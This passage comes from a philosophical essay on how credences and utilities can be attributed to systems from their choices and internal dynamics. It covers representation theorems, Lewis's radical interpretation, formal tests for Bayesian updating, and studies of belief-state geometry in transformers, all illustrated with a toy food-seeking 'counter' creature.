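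*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a general recipe for changing the probabilities and utilities while keeping expected utilities the same. We can replace *p* with almost any other probability function *q*, as long as every state with positive probability under *p* also has positive probability under *q*. We then multiply the utility of each consequence in state *s* by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). In the expected utility calculation, *q*(*s*) cancels, which leaves the original sums. An event that was more likely than another under the old credences can even be less likely under the new ones.

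We can also keep the utilities and change the rule for combining them with credences. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences which fit the expected-utility model also fit models whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. In a standard version of his example, we replace each probability *p* with *c* = 9*p* + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10, and value an act by adding up *cu* − *u* instead of *pu*. For the original counter at a count of 2, *c* is about 9.47 for "left" and 1.53 for "right". Digging left is worth 8.47 × 1 + 0.53 × (−6), or about 5.29. The new rule multiplies every act's expected utility by nine, so no preference changes.

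Zynda's numbers may describe the same mind, with its credences measured on another scale, as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends a view of this kind, structural realism, on which credences are psychologically real but several numerical schemes can describe them equally well. On this view, rescaled credences like Zynda's are the same credences in a new notation, but the credences we get by making utilities depend on the state are different ones.

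This seems right. A creature that thinks the food is probably on the right differs from one that has no opinion, whatever scale we use. Zynda's example shows that we shouldn't read too much into the 0-to-1 scale. State-dependent utility is the more serious problem for getting credences from choices, because a realist can't dismiss it as a change of notation.

### Representing an agent and describing her mind

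Even if there were only one representation, we would need a reason to think it described the agent's actual attitudes. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems show only that we *can* represent an agent with suitable preferences as having certain credences and utilities. It doesn't follow that she has them, or that she has any credences at all. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise finds that nothing in the theorems shows that the probability function we construct from preferences must match the agent's degrees of belief.

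Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek use the example of a Zen monk in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) to argue that someone can have credences about the world but no preferences between outcomes. If the monk is indifferent between all acts, we can represent him as maximising expected utility with any credences, provided we give every outcome the same utility. We therefore cannot infer his credences from his preferences.

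One reply is that decision theory defines what credences and utilities are. Lewis thought that it systematised common-sense claims about belief, desire and choice. If having certain credences just is having preferences that fit them, there's no further question about whether the representation is accurate. The monk is a problem for this view unless his credences can also depend on something else about him, such as how he would respond to evidence. The view also requires a unique representation, or at least rivals that differ only in ways that don't matter.

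### Can the theorems help a radical interpreter?

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson examine whether Lewis's all-knowing interpreter could use a representation theorem to work out what someone believes. They assume that there is a fact about what the person believes, so an interpreter who can't break a tie between conflicting attributions has failed. They argue that existing theorems fail to rule out enough attributions, impose conditions too strict for ordinary people to meet, or rely on information that the interpreter can't get from the physical facts.

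Lewis and Davidson both appealed to a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. Jeffrey's agents have preferences between propositions, which we can think of as pieces of news. His axioms are fairly undemanding, but they allow the same preferences to fit more than one combination of credences and utilities.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson illustrate this with Karla, who would like both of these to be true:

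- It will snow in London, and she will have a successful career.
- It will snow in Copenhagen, and she will have a successful career.

Suppose we give her credence 0.4 in the London proposition, with utility 1, and credence 0.5 in the Copenhagen one, with utility 0.2. We set the utility of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0. If we then multiply her credence in every proposition by 1 plus half its utility, and divide its utility by the same amount, the London proposition gets credence 0.6 and utility 0.67, and the Copenhagen one gets 0.55 and 0.18. The product of credence and utility is still 0.4 for London and 0.1 for Copenhagen.

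If nothing has a utility of −2 or lower, the new credences obey the laws of probability and all of Karla's preferences stay the same. But on the first attribution she thinks the Copenhagen proposition is more likely, and on the second she thinks the London one is.

We could rule out such changes by assuming that Karla's utilities have no upper or lower limit, since any such change would then produce a negative probability somewhere. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's utilities are unlimited in this way. Even if some people's are, it would be odd if only those people could have beliefs.

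Savage avoids the problem by requiring preferences over many more acts, some of which are impossible. If Karla thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity soon, his theory requires an act that has the same consequence whether that happens or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. A later theorem by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu needs only two such constant acts instead of one for each consequence, but even two raise this difficulty. An interpreter can't observe Karla choosing an impossible act, and she may have no preferences about it.

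Other decision theorists add information. James Joyce takes as given which propositions an agent is more confident of than others, but choices don't reveal this, so it is part of what the interpreter was trying to find out. Richard Bradley proved a uniqueness result by including preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if it is beef. We can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but it's hard to see what choice would reveal which conditional she prefers.

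All these approaches start from preferences, which are mental states too. Lewis said little about how to derive preferences from Karl's movements, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say only that this is arguably possible.

They make a good case that existing representation theorems can't do what Lewis and Davidson wanted. They offer much less support for their confident claim that no interpreter could work out beliefs and desires directly from physics, without going through preferences. Their trilemma doesn't cover a theory that begins with the mechanisms inside Karla's head, so if such a theory fails, it must fail for other reasons.

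### Different options and different evidence

Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, agrees that choices leave credences and utilities badly underdetermined, but doesn't think Savage's demanding axioms are the main reason. Even with a very rich set of acts, the representation theorems require different facts about choice from those Lewis used.

Applying a theorem like Savage's requires facts about what Karl would choose if his *options* were different, whereas Lewis's account uses facts about what Karl would do if his *evidence* had been different. The counter's policy contains only facts of the second kind. It specifies what the creature would do after any sequence of cues, but not whether it would rather bet on a wheel if given that option.

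We can't usually work out all of a system's preferences from its choices. Suppose that Karl has 100 options and we want to know whether he prefers the 83rd to the 84th. He will pick his favourite, so unless that is one of these two, we don't learn which of them he prefers. To compare them by changing his evidence, we would need evidence that ruled out the other 98 and changed nothing else. Actual sensory evidence comes with particular sights and sounds, so it would change other things too.

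Asking what Karl would choose if those two options were the only ones would be simpler, but it may not measure the beliefs we want, because he can't respond to a change in his options unless he learns about it. If he came to believe that he could no longer sing, sit down or leave the room, he would have to revise much of what he believes about the world, and his choice would reflect those revised beliefs. Elliott accepts that this matters less when we take away only a few options, but an interpreter needs comparisons across a very wide range. The same problem affects our wheel, because a creature that understood bets on wheels would have many beliefs that the counter lacks.

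Elliott also reconstructs Lewis's own argument, which applies when Karl has beliefs or desires about differences that never show up in his evidence or behaviour. Suppose he receives the same evidence and behaves the same way in three possible worlds, which might differ only in some remote event. One attribution gives these worlds credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and utilities of 3, 6 and 9. Another gives them credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and utilities of 7, 7 and 5. Both attributions give the three worlds a total credence of 0.6 and a credence-weighted average utility of 7.

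Karl's evidence never rules out one of the three worlds without ruling out the other two, and each of his options is the same with respect to all three. The two attributions therefore predict the same behaviour throughout his life, even though one makes the third world the most likely of the three and the other gives it zero probability. Lewis thought we should reject some of these attributions as unreasonable, which requires principles beyond whether an attribution fits the evidence and choices.

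If separate parts of Karl's brain carry his credences and his utilities, we can ask what would happen if we combined the credences from one attribution with the utilities from the other. The first set of credences with the second set of utilities gives an average of 6, and the opposite combination gives 4.5. This is a slight improvement, because we could in principle use the internal causal roles of the credences to tell the two attributions apart.

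The test doesn't rule out every rival attribution. If we reverse the order of the numbers in the first attribution, giving credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and utilities of 9, 6 and 3, each part keeps the same causal role. Still, the test shows that facts about a system's parts can distinguish between attributions that fit its choices equally well.

Elliott sees a more limited use for representation theorems. They can show how preferences relate to credences and utilities inside a mind, and may help someone who wants to reduce one kind of mental state to another. But they don't show how to get from behaviour to any of these states.

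### A goal for every policy

Our readings of the counter all assume that it wants food and has beliefs about where the food is. If we drop that assumption, many more attributions are possible. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study the case where we know a system's whole policy and may attribute to it any goal and any beliefs about its environment.

Their setting has discrete time steps and finitely many inputs and outputs. They combine the attributed goal and beliefs in a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that receives the system's actions and returns inputs, possibly at random. At each step it also signals whether success occurs, but the system doesn't receive this signal. A policy is optimal if it maximizes the probability that success occurs at least once. The imagined environment needn't resemble the real one, since it represents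 what the observer takes the system to believe.

With this much freedom, every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, all policies are equally good. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask when a policy is *uniquely* optimal, so that no other policy does as well given the attributed goal and beliefs. They prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that the same history of inputs always leads to the same action.

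One direction of the proof is simple. A policy that chooses at random is a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, those policies are optimal too, so the mixture can't be the only optimal policy. For the other direction, the proof uses an environment in which the system permanently loses all chance of success as soon as it departs from its policy.

To apply this construction to the counter, we can imagine an environment that sends left cues, right cues and bells at random, so that any finite sequence might occur. As long as the creature has followed its rule so far, each further correct response has a 50% chance of bringing success. The first incorrect response removes all further chances. If the creature follows its rule forever, it will succeed with probability 1. If it first breaks the rule at the third step, it has had only two chances, and its probability of success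 is 3/4. Any other policy might break the rule, so the counter's policy is the unique best one.

On this reading, the counter believes that its world rewards this exact pattern of digging and leaving, and it has no beliefs about buried food. We can give the same kind of reading to a rock that always stays put, or to a creature that digs left whenever it has received a prime number of cues.

McGregor and colleagues describe their result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". We can't recognise agents just by finding that their behaviour is uniquely optimal for some goal and some beliefs. They contrast this result with the theorems of Savage and others, which start from preferences and leave representations that differ in fairly simple ways. When we start from behaviour alone, the attributions that fit can be very different in character. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* notes that less trivial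 environments may specify the same behaviour as the artificial one in the proof. The world with buried food seems to be one such environment for the counter.

The theorem doesn't imply that all these attributions are equally good. McGregor and colleagues' framework determines which attributions are consistent with a policy but not which are better or more natural, and they consider this a crucial gap. They suspect that it will rarely, if ever, be useful to explain a real agent by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does. They also note that their attributions don't distinguish between beliefs with the same factual content, such as the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits and the belief that the square of the number of biscuits in it is 49.

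One suggestion is that the answer may lie in bounded rationality, which compares a system only with others that have similar limits on memory or other resources. This changes which policies can be uniquely optimal. In a well-known puzzle, a driver has to turn off at the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. The best policy that doesn't use memory is to turn off at each exit with a certain probability.

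But limits of this kind don't exclude the artificial reading of the counter, because a policy that does better than all others also does better than those in any smaller group. To exclude that reading, we would have to restrict the goals and beliefs we may attribute as well as the policies we compare.

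## When do a system's internal states behave like updated beliefs?

We can attribute to the counter the belief that its world rewards one exact pattern of digging, but this ignores the cell that does the counting. If we look at the cell, we can apply a stricter requirement. If its charge carries a credence about food, then each time evidence arrives, the charge must change in a way that matches the update Bayes' rule requires. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) turns this idea into an exact test.

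### Checking each update

They start with a machine that has a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule for which state comes next. An *interpretation map* assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over something hidden from the machine. For the counter, the hidden thing is the food's location, and our usual map assigns a credence of 0.8 in "left" to a count of 1. An interpretation also needs a *model*, the view we attribute to the machine about how the hidden thing produces its inputs. Our usual model is that each cue is right 80% of the time.

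Take a deterministic machine and a hidden thing that never changes, and suppose that input *s* takes the machine from state *m* to state *m*′. Let ψ(*h* | *m*) be the credence in hypothesis *h* that the map assigns to state *m*, and let φ(*s* | *h*) be the probability of the input if *h* is true, according to the model. The interpretation is consistent if, for every state and every input,

ψ(*h* | *m*′) = ψ(*h* | *m*) φ(*s* | *h*) / Σ ψ(*g* | *m*) φ(*s* | *g*),

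where the sum runs over all the hypotheses *g*. In words, the credence we assign to the new state must be the one we get by starting with the credences of the old state and updating them on the input by Bayes' rule.

Like the test for implementing a computation, this one compares two routes. We can map the state to a credence and then update the credence, or let the machine change and then map its new state. If the counter is at 1 when a left cue arrives, the first route gives (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 16/17, or about 0.94. On the second route, the count rises to 2, which our map also assigns 16/17. The routes agree at every other count too.

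They also agree if we attribute a reliability of 0.9. The credence at a count of 1 is then 0.9. A left cue should raise it to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, which is the credence the second reading assigns to a count of 2. Virgo and colleagues describe an almost identical machine and interpret it with a reliability of 0.75. Any reliability between 0 and 1 would also pass the test, as would any starting credence, including the 0.2 we gave to the creature that cares more about food on the left. The test therefore does not decide between our readings.

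### What fails the test

The test rules out some attributions. Suppose we attribute to the counter the belief that cues are right 90% of the time when the food is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. A left cue should then multiply the odds on "left" by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and a right cue should divide them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. One cue of each kind would leave the odds at about 0.38 times their original value. But the counter stores only a difference, so the count would be back where it started, and a single count can't correspond to two different credences. We therefore can't attribute to the counter a belief that cues are more reliable on one side than on the other.

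Now suppose the cell saturates at 2 in each direction. A left cue at a count of 2 then leaves the state unchanged, so it must leave the credence unchanged too. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by *k*, which changes any odds other than zero and infinity unless *k* is 1 and the cue is uninformative. With an informative cue, the creature must therefore be certain at a count of 2. It must also have been certain at every other count, because a fallible cue can't make an uncertain creature certain. The saturating counter therefore can't match Bayesian updating on any cue that is informative but fallible, unless the creature is certain from the start.

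Oddly, the creature passes if we say that it takes its cues to be infallible. One left cue then makes it certain that the food is on the left, and further left cues don't change its credence. If a right cue follows, the creature receives an input to which it gave zero probability, which Virgo et al. call *subjectively impossible*. Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to respond to such an input, so they allow any response, including a return to a count of 0 and a credence of 0.5.

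Random errors are harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating. If the creature occasionally fails to register a left cue at a count of 1, the same input can leave it at 1 or 2. Bayes' rule gives only one credence after that input, so both states must carry it, and the creature can't be more confident at 2 than at 1. Virgo and colleagues showed that the possible interpretations of a finite machine depend only on which transitions can occur, however improbable they are. If every state can follow every other after any input, the machine has only trivial interpretations, which assign the same credences to all its states.

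Neurons respond somewhat differently each time an animal receives the same stimulus. If we took every physically possible slip into account, brains would probably have no informative credences under the exact test. To attribute such credences to a brain, we would have to idealise its dynamics or accept approximate updating, which this test does not cover.

### What passes too easily

The test requires a machine to update its beliefs consistently, but the beliefs need not be true. It depends only on how the machine changes in response to its inputs, so we can apply it without knowing what produces them. If someone replaced the counter's cues with coin tosses, the counter would still pass, and on our usual interpretation it would still treat each toss as 80% reliable evidence about food. Virgo and colleagues intended this, because a system that reasons well in one environment may reason the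 same way when moved to another. A machine's model can even have the wrong causal structure. For example, we might interpret a machine as assuming that its inputs are independent when each one depends on the last.

This allows for error, but it also allows models that have nothing to do with a creature's life. The full version of the test lets the hidden thing change over time. Suppose the saturating counter's prey lives in a row of five burrows. Each left cue means the prey has just tried to move one burrow left, each right cue means it has tried to move one burrow right, and the prey stays where it is if there is no burrow in that direction. A creature that starts out certain that the prey is in the middle burrow will always know where the prey is, because the count always matches the burrow. The saturating counter therefore passes the test perfectly on this interpretation.

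We can interpret any deterministic machine's states as updated beliefs by inventing a hidden world that copies those states. We learn little from such an interpretation unless we have some reason to prefer one model to another, as with the artificial environment that makes any deterministic policy uniquely optimal.

The same physical states can carry credences about different things under two sensible models, with both sets of credences updating correctly. Virgo and his colleagues describe a machine that keeps separate tallies of two kinds of input. We can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin, which could be anything from 0 to 1. But the tallies also determine the difference between them, so every interpretation of the counter applies to this machine too. When the counter's states are interpreted as credences about where food is, two left cues lead to the same credence as three left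 cues and one right cue, 16/17 that the food is on the left. On the coin interpretation, if all biases were equally likely at the start, the machine should expect another left cue with probability 3/4 after the first history and 2/3 after the second.

Virgo and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from a machine's internal dynamics which of its consistent interpretations is right. They leave open whether we could tell from something outside the machine, such as its designer's intentions or the interpretation for which evolution selected it.

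### Adding goals

A creature with credences but no goals would have no reason to dig. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extended the test to machines that act. A POMDP, or *partially observable Markov decision process*, is a decision problem with five parts:

- a set of hidden states of the world
- a set of actions
- a set of inputs that the agent may receive
- the probability of each next hidden state and input, given the current hidden state and action
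- a reward for each combination of hidden state and action.

Solving the problem means finding the actions that maximise expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The robot that Kaelbling and colleagues described faces this kind of problem, and its best action depends only on its current credences.

To interpret a machine as solving such a problem, Biehl and Virgo first require its attributed credences to update correctly, given both its inputs and the effects of its actions. They then add a condition on its output:

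output in state *m* = best action for the credences assigned to *m*.

The machine never receives the rewards. They belong to the interpretation, along with the hidden states.

Biehl and Virgo built an example machine from a problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number *m* between 0 and 1, and at each step the machine receives one of two inputs. It outputs 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. A set of formulas gives the next value of *m*. On their interpretation, *m* is the machine's credence that the world is in hidden state 1 rather than hidden state 2.

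We can check one step. Let *m* be 0.1, so the machine gives output 1. In Sondik's problem, this action keeps the world in state 1 with probability 0.2 and moves it from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.5. The credence in state 1 should therefore become 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. The machine then receives input 1, which has probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new credence is 0.094/(0.094 + 0.318), or about 0.23. The machine's own formula for this case, 15/(6*m* + 20) − 1/2, also gives 0.23. This is above 0.1188, so the machine gives output 2 next.

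Output 1 has a payoff of 4 in state 1 and −4 in state 2, and output 2 has payoffs of 0 and −3. Biehl and Virgo label these numbers as rewards, but the machine's outputs make sense only if they are costs, and the title of Sondik's paper refers to costs. For example, when *m* is 1, the machine gives output 2, which has a payoff of 0, although output 1 has a payoff of 4. Checking that the machine updates correctly couldn't have revealed the mislabelling, because updating doesn't involve payoffs.

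If we treat the numbers as losses, the two outputs have equal expected losses for the current step when *m* is 0.2. The machine switches to output 2 at a lower credence because, near the switch, output 2 also makes the high-loss state 1 less likely at the next step.

The counter's decisions are simpler, since it doesn't control the bell and only has to choose the option with the greatest expected utility when the bell rings. Our two readings, with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 and disutilities of 6 and 30 for a failed dig, satisfy both conditions. A much stranger attribution, which reverses both the creature's beliefs and its desires, also passes every test so far. Suppose the creature thinks its cues are right only 20% of the time, so that it takes a left cue as evidence that the food is on the right, and suppose it hates finding food (utility −6) and enjoys digging where there is none (utility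 1). At a count of 2 it has credence 16/17 that the food is on the right, so digging left has an expected utility of 16/17 − 6/17 = 10/17, the same as on our usual reading.

### How goals affect updating

Biehl and Virgo build Bayesian updating into their definition. McGregor and colleagues instead ask what kind of updating follows if we assume only that a system's policy is optimal for the goal and beliefs we attribute to it. As before, the goal is for success to happen at least once, and the system receives no signal when it does.

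They give the example of an agent that has a 90% chance of succeeding on the first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where only action B brings success. Its inputs don't reveal which environment it is in. By ordinary updating, it should have credence 0.9 that it is in X. But a second success adds nothing, so its choice matters only in Y. If B always works in Y, choosing B raises the probability of at least one success from 0.9 to 1, so B is the best policy even though the agent is more likely to be in X.

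We can describe this agent as choosing the best action for its current beliefs only if we say that it updates on its inputs, its actions, and not yet having succeeded, even if it has succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*. They prove that if a policy is optimal for an attributed goal and beliefs, the rest of the policy after any possible history is optimal for the goal and beliefs updated in this way. The updated attribution is always permissible, but it is usually one of many.

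We can restore ordinary updating by changing the goal. If only the first success counts, the agent can keep its credence of 0.9 that it is in X and still choose B, because nothing it does in X matters. This change doesn't affect any policy's probability of achieving the goal. Whether the agent updates normally therefore depends on how we describe its goal, so we can't determine how it updates without also determining what it wants.

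The theorem can fail when a system's memory is limited. It holds if, for any two policies the system could have, it could also have one that follows the first until a particular history occurs and then switches to the second. A driver who can't remember which exits he has passed can't switch in this way, and McGregor and colleagues found that no attribution that updates by value-laden filtering fits his best policy.

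### Taking the model from the world

Karl Friston's free energy principle also treats a system's internal states as encoding probability distributions over what lies outside it. But it derives the model from the system's actual environment. In the versions that Virgo and colleagues examined, the system and its environment settle into a stable long-run pattern. For each sensory state, we find the average internal state and the average external state. Pairing these averages gives a map from internal to external states, and we take each internal state to encode a bell-shaped distribution centred on the external state it maps to.

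The counter doesn't satisfy the mathematical assumptions, because its count tends to drift away from zero instead of settling down. But we can still apply the general idea by checking how often the food is on the left when the count is 1. The answer is 80%, because the cues are correct that often. We would therefore choose the reading with a reliability of 0.8 over the one with 0.9, which no consistency test allowed us to do.

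The drawback of deriving a creature's model from its environment is that the model can't be wrong about that environment. If we moved the counter somewhere with cues that are right only 60% of the time and derived its model from there, its credence at a count of 1 would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, although nothing inside it had changed. It seems more natural to say that the creature still has a credence of 0.8 and is now overconfident. We could reply that its model should match the environment in which it evolved, but then we need a reason for picking that environment.

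McGregor and colleagues likewise note that work on the free energy principle tends to look for a single privileged set of beliefs, whereas they consider every set that fits. The principle also concerns approximate rather than exact inference, and Virgo, Biehl and McGregor did not know whether it is based on a consistency equation of its own.

### Does success require a model?

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. If so, we might infer from a creature's success in coping with its surroundings that it has beliefs about them. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) say in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the original theorem applied only to regulators that were not unnecessarily complex. They proved a more general result by changing what it means to have a model.

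The beliefs in the theorem are sets of possibilities without probabilities. Suppose a room's temperature rises one degree per step when a heater is on and falls one degree when it is off. The controller turns the heater off when a sensor reports that the room has reached 22 degrees, and on when it reports 20. If the room starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, its temperature cycles between 20 and 22 forever.

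At the start of a step, the temperature is 20 or 21 if the heater is on, and 21 or 22 if it is off. We can interpret the controller as believing exactly this in each of its two states. If it believes that the temperature is 20 or 21 and the heater is on, it should expect 21 or 22 one step later. If the sensor reports 22, the controller switches to the "off" state, whose belief allows 22. If the sensor reports nothing, the temperature must be 21, but the controller stays in the "on" state, whose belief allows both 20 and 21. The controller loses some information, which the theorem permits, but it does not rule out anything that might be true.

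The theorem generalises this. We choose a set of good combinations of agent state and environment state, and call the agent a good regulator if there is some group of these combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. We attribute to each agent state a belief, which is the set of environment states paired with it in the group. These beliefs update consistently exactly when the agent and environment can't leave the group. Every good regulator therefore has beliefs that update consistently and according to which its goal is always satisfied.

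The result is general because the beliefs can be trivial. A working doorstop is a good regulator with only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. The beliefs attributed to a detective who eliminates suspects one by one change a good deal. Virgo and colleagues do not think the theorem shows that we should take a doorstop's beliefs seriously. They also stress that an observer has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as good, and which group of combinations to use.

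The theorem is little help with credences. If cues are fallible, food might be on either side at any count, so beliefs of this kind would always allow both sides and couldn't distinguish a credence of 0.8 from one of 0.9 or even 0.5. The proof also assumes that the agent and environment are deterministic, and according to the paper, it isn't obvious how to extend it to chance processes.

### Belief states in trained networks

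Researchers have also looked for updated credences inside artificial neural networks. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The sequences came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. The networks received only the symbols, but the experimenters knew the process, so they could calculate the credences about its hidden state that an ideal Bayesian observer would have after any sequence.

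An ideal observer needs credences about a process's hidden state, not just a prediction of the next symbol. One illustration is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. After "01", an observer who has just started watching knows that a random bit comes next. After "10", the next symbol is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but this is because the observer might have seen either a 1 and then a random 0, or a random 1 and then the 0 that starts the pattern. So "01" and "10" lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but to different credences about the hidden state, which will matter for later predictions.

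The main experiment used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three symbols. Credences in three states add up to 1, so we can plot each set as a point in a triangle. The ideal credences for Mess3 form a fractal there. Shai and his colleagues recorded 64 numbers from the network's final layer for each input and position, then used linear regression to map these numbers to the ideal credences. The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal.

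The fractal appeared gradually during training, so it wasn't simply a product of the network's architecture. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. In a control that shuffled the ideal credences between inputs, the best map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. A linear map is also far more limited than the non-linear maps that can match an untrained network to an algorithm, so it is less likely to be computing the credences itself.

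The experimenters used a second process to test whether the networks tracked more than their next prediction. This process has 36 distinct sets of ideal credences, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The experimenters measured the distances between the internal representations of these credences. These distances closely matched those between the ideal credences, with an *R*² of 0.95 (a perfect linear fit would be 1), but matched those between next-symbol predictions much less closely, with an *R*² of 0.31. However, the credences could be read linearly only from all the layers together.

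These results don't fully determine what the credences are about, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. Shai and his co-authors used the smallest one. They also mentioned a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without a linear representation of the ideal credences, so good prediction doesn't require one. They showed that ideal credences can be decoded from the network's internal states, but acknowledged that they hadn't directly tested whether the network used these states to carry out Bayesian updating.

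Some later work looks at how a network could build such states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer, as moving information around the space of possible credences. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports a result that resembles the counter. Small transformers had to predict variables with a hidden common cause, and one coordinate of their activity carried the direction of the evidence about that cause. Another part of the network tracked how many variables it had observed.

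Interventions give better evidence that a network uses these states. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), the data came from interacting agents, and each agent's belief state could be read linearly from a transformer's activity. The experimenters replaced the part of the activity that carried a belief with what it would have been after a different sequence. The network's next prediction changed to suit that other sequence, as it should if the network used the belief, and was almost as accurate as when an unaltered network predicted from the sequence it was given. The experimenters also mixed the old and new beliefs in varying amounts, and concluded that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs instead of memorising particular cases.

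Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available language models, rather than small specialised networks, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave each language model sequences of 20,000 symbols generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models had to infer each process from the sequence, and their predictions stopped improving after roughly 5,000 to 10,000 symbols. Linear maps could then recover the ideal credences from the models' internal activity, with peak *R*² values from 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers altered the relevant part of this activity to carry a suitable credence, the models predicted about as well as before, but substituting an unrelated credence made their predictions much worse.

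These interventions show that the states affect what the networks predict, but they are less informative about the parts of a credence that don't affect the prediction of the next symbol. Changing a credence usually changes that prediction too, so the network might be using only the part of the credence that determines it. To test whether the network uses the rest, an experimenter has to change the credence without changing the next prediction, then look for differences in predictions later in the sequence.

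Balcells and colleagues also made a comparison that bears on our two readings of the counter. They gave a language model a sequence from one process and tried to decode the credences of an observer who read the same sequence but assumed different probabilities. This is like looking in the counter's cell for the credences of someone who takes its cues to be 90% reliable. The decoding worked well when the two processes were similar and poorly when they were not. But it was noticeably more accurate than the similarity between this observer's credences and those of an observer who assumed the right probabilities would explain. The models' activity therefore carried information about credences that fit the wrong process as well as those that fit the right one. The experimenters knew which process was the right one because they had generated the sequences themselves.

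## Which principles could pick one interpretation out of many?

We predict the same digging whether we take the counter to treat its cues as 80% or 90% reliable, and either way the credences we attribute update correctly. The same is true of the reversed attribution, on which the creature hates finding food and thinks most cues point the wrong way. If only one of these attributions is right, we need principles that exclude some attributions even though they fit the creature's choices and internal changes. Lewis proposed the best-known set.

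### Lewis's six principles

Lewis took his principles from common sense. People share a rough theory of how beliefs and desires relate to one another, to perception and to action. Lewis held that this theory implicitly defines our concepts of belief and desire, so nothing counts as Karl's beliefs and desires unless it more or less conforms to the theory.

The *rationalisation principle* requires the attributed beliefs and desires to give Karl good reasons for what he does. In Lewis's decision-theoretic terms, Karl's actual behaviour at a given time should have the greatest expected utility of all the ways he could behave then, or tie for it. This rules out mixing our two readings of the counter, although each reading on its own satisfies the principle. If the creature took its cues to be 80% reliable and gave a failed dig a utility of −30, digging at a count of 2 would be worth 16/17 − 30/17,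 or about −0.82, so it should leave.

Under the *principle of charity*, we should interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. A crude version would attribute our own beliefs and desires to him as far as possible. Lewis preferred a version that allows for differences in evidence. It requires that the same method of learning from experience would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. The same basic values must also produce our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's desires given his. If people have lied to Karl about lions all his life, we should attribute to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. Charity rules out the reversed attribution because a basic aversion to finding food makes no sense to us in a creature that spends its life looking for food.

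The other four principles concern language. Lewis used the example of "Ionlay!", a sentence of Karl's that means a lion is present.

- *Truthfulness* links meanings to attitudes. Karl should want to avoid uttering "Ionlay!" when there is no lion, and he should come to believe there is a lion when he hears it. This rules out translating it as "dinner is ready" if everyone who hears it climbs a tree.
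- *Generativity* requires a finite and fairly uniform set of rules for the meanings of sentences. This rules out a translation that gives each sentence a meaning unrelated to the meanings of its parts.
- *Manifestation* requires that the sentences Karl could be brought to utter normally express things he believes. This rules out beliefs that he constantly contradicts, unless he has a reason to deceive people.
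- The *triangle principle* requires Karl's attitudes to be the same whichever language we express them in. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he can't have a credence of 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other.

Lewis was inclined to settle Karl's attitudes first and the meanings of his sentences afterwards. He would settle the attitudes by rationalisation and charity, treating Karl's speech as more behaviour to rationalise. The counter has no language, so only rationalisation and charity are available for it.

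### From Karl to Karl's kind

Suppose an injury disconnects one counter's cell from its limbs, so the creature never digs. Its cell still reaches 220 millivolts after two left cues. If we consider this creature alone, we have little reason to read that voltage as a credence of 0.94, because the voltage no longer affects its behavior.

Lewis (1983) discussed such cases in a postscript in *Philosophical Papers*, returning to his example of a calculator. Suppose one calculator is defective, so that a hardware state no longer does its usual job. We still say that the state stores the same number, because of the job it generally does in calculators of that model. Similarly, we should look for the best scheme of interpretation for Karl's whole kind, including how its members might have been in other circumstances. The scheme assigns attitudes to physical states, and Karl has whatever attitudes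 it assigns to the states he is in, even if they fit his own behaviour badly. The injured counter therefore still has credence 0.94.

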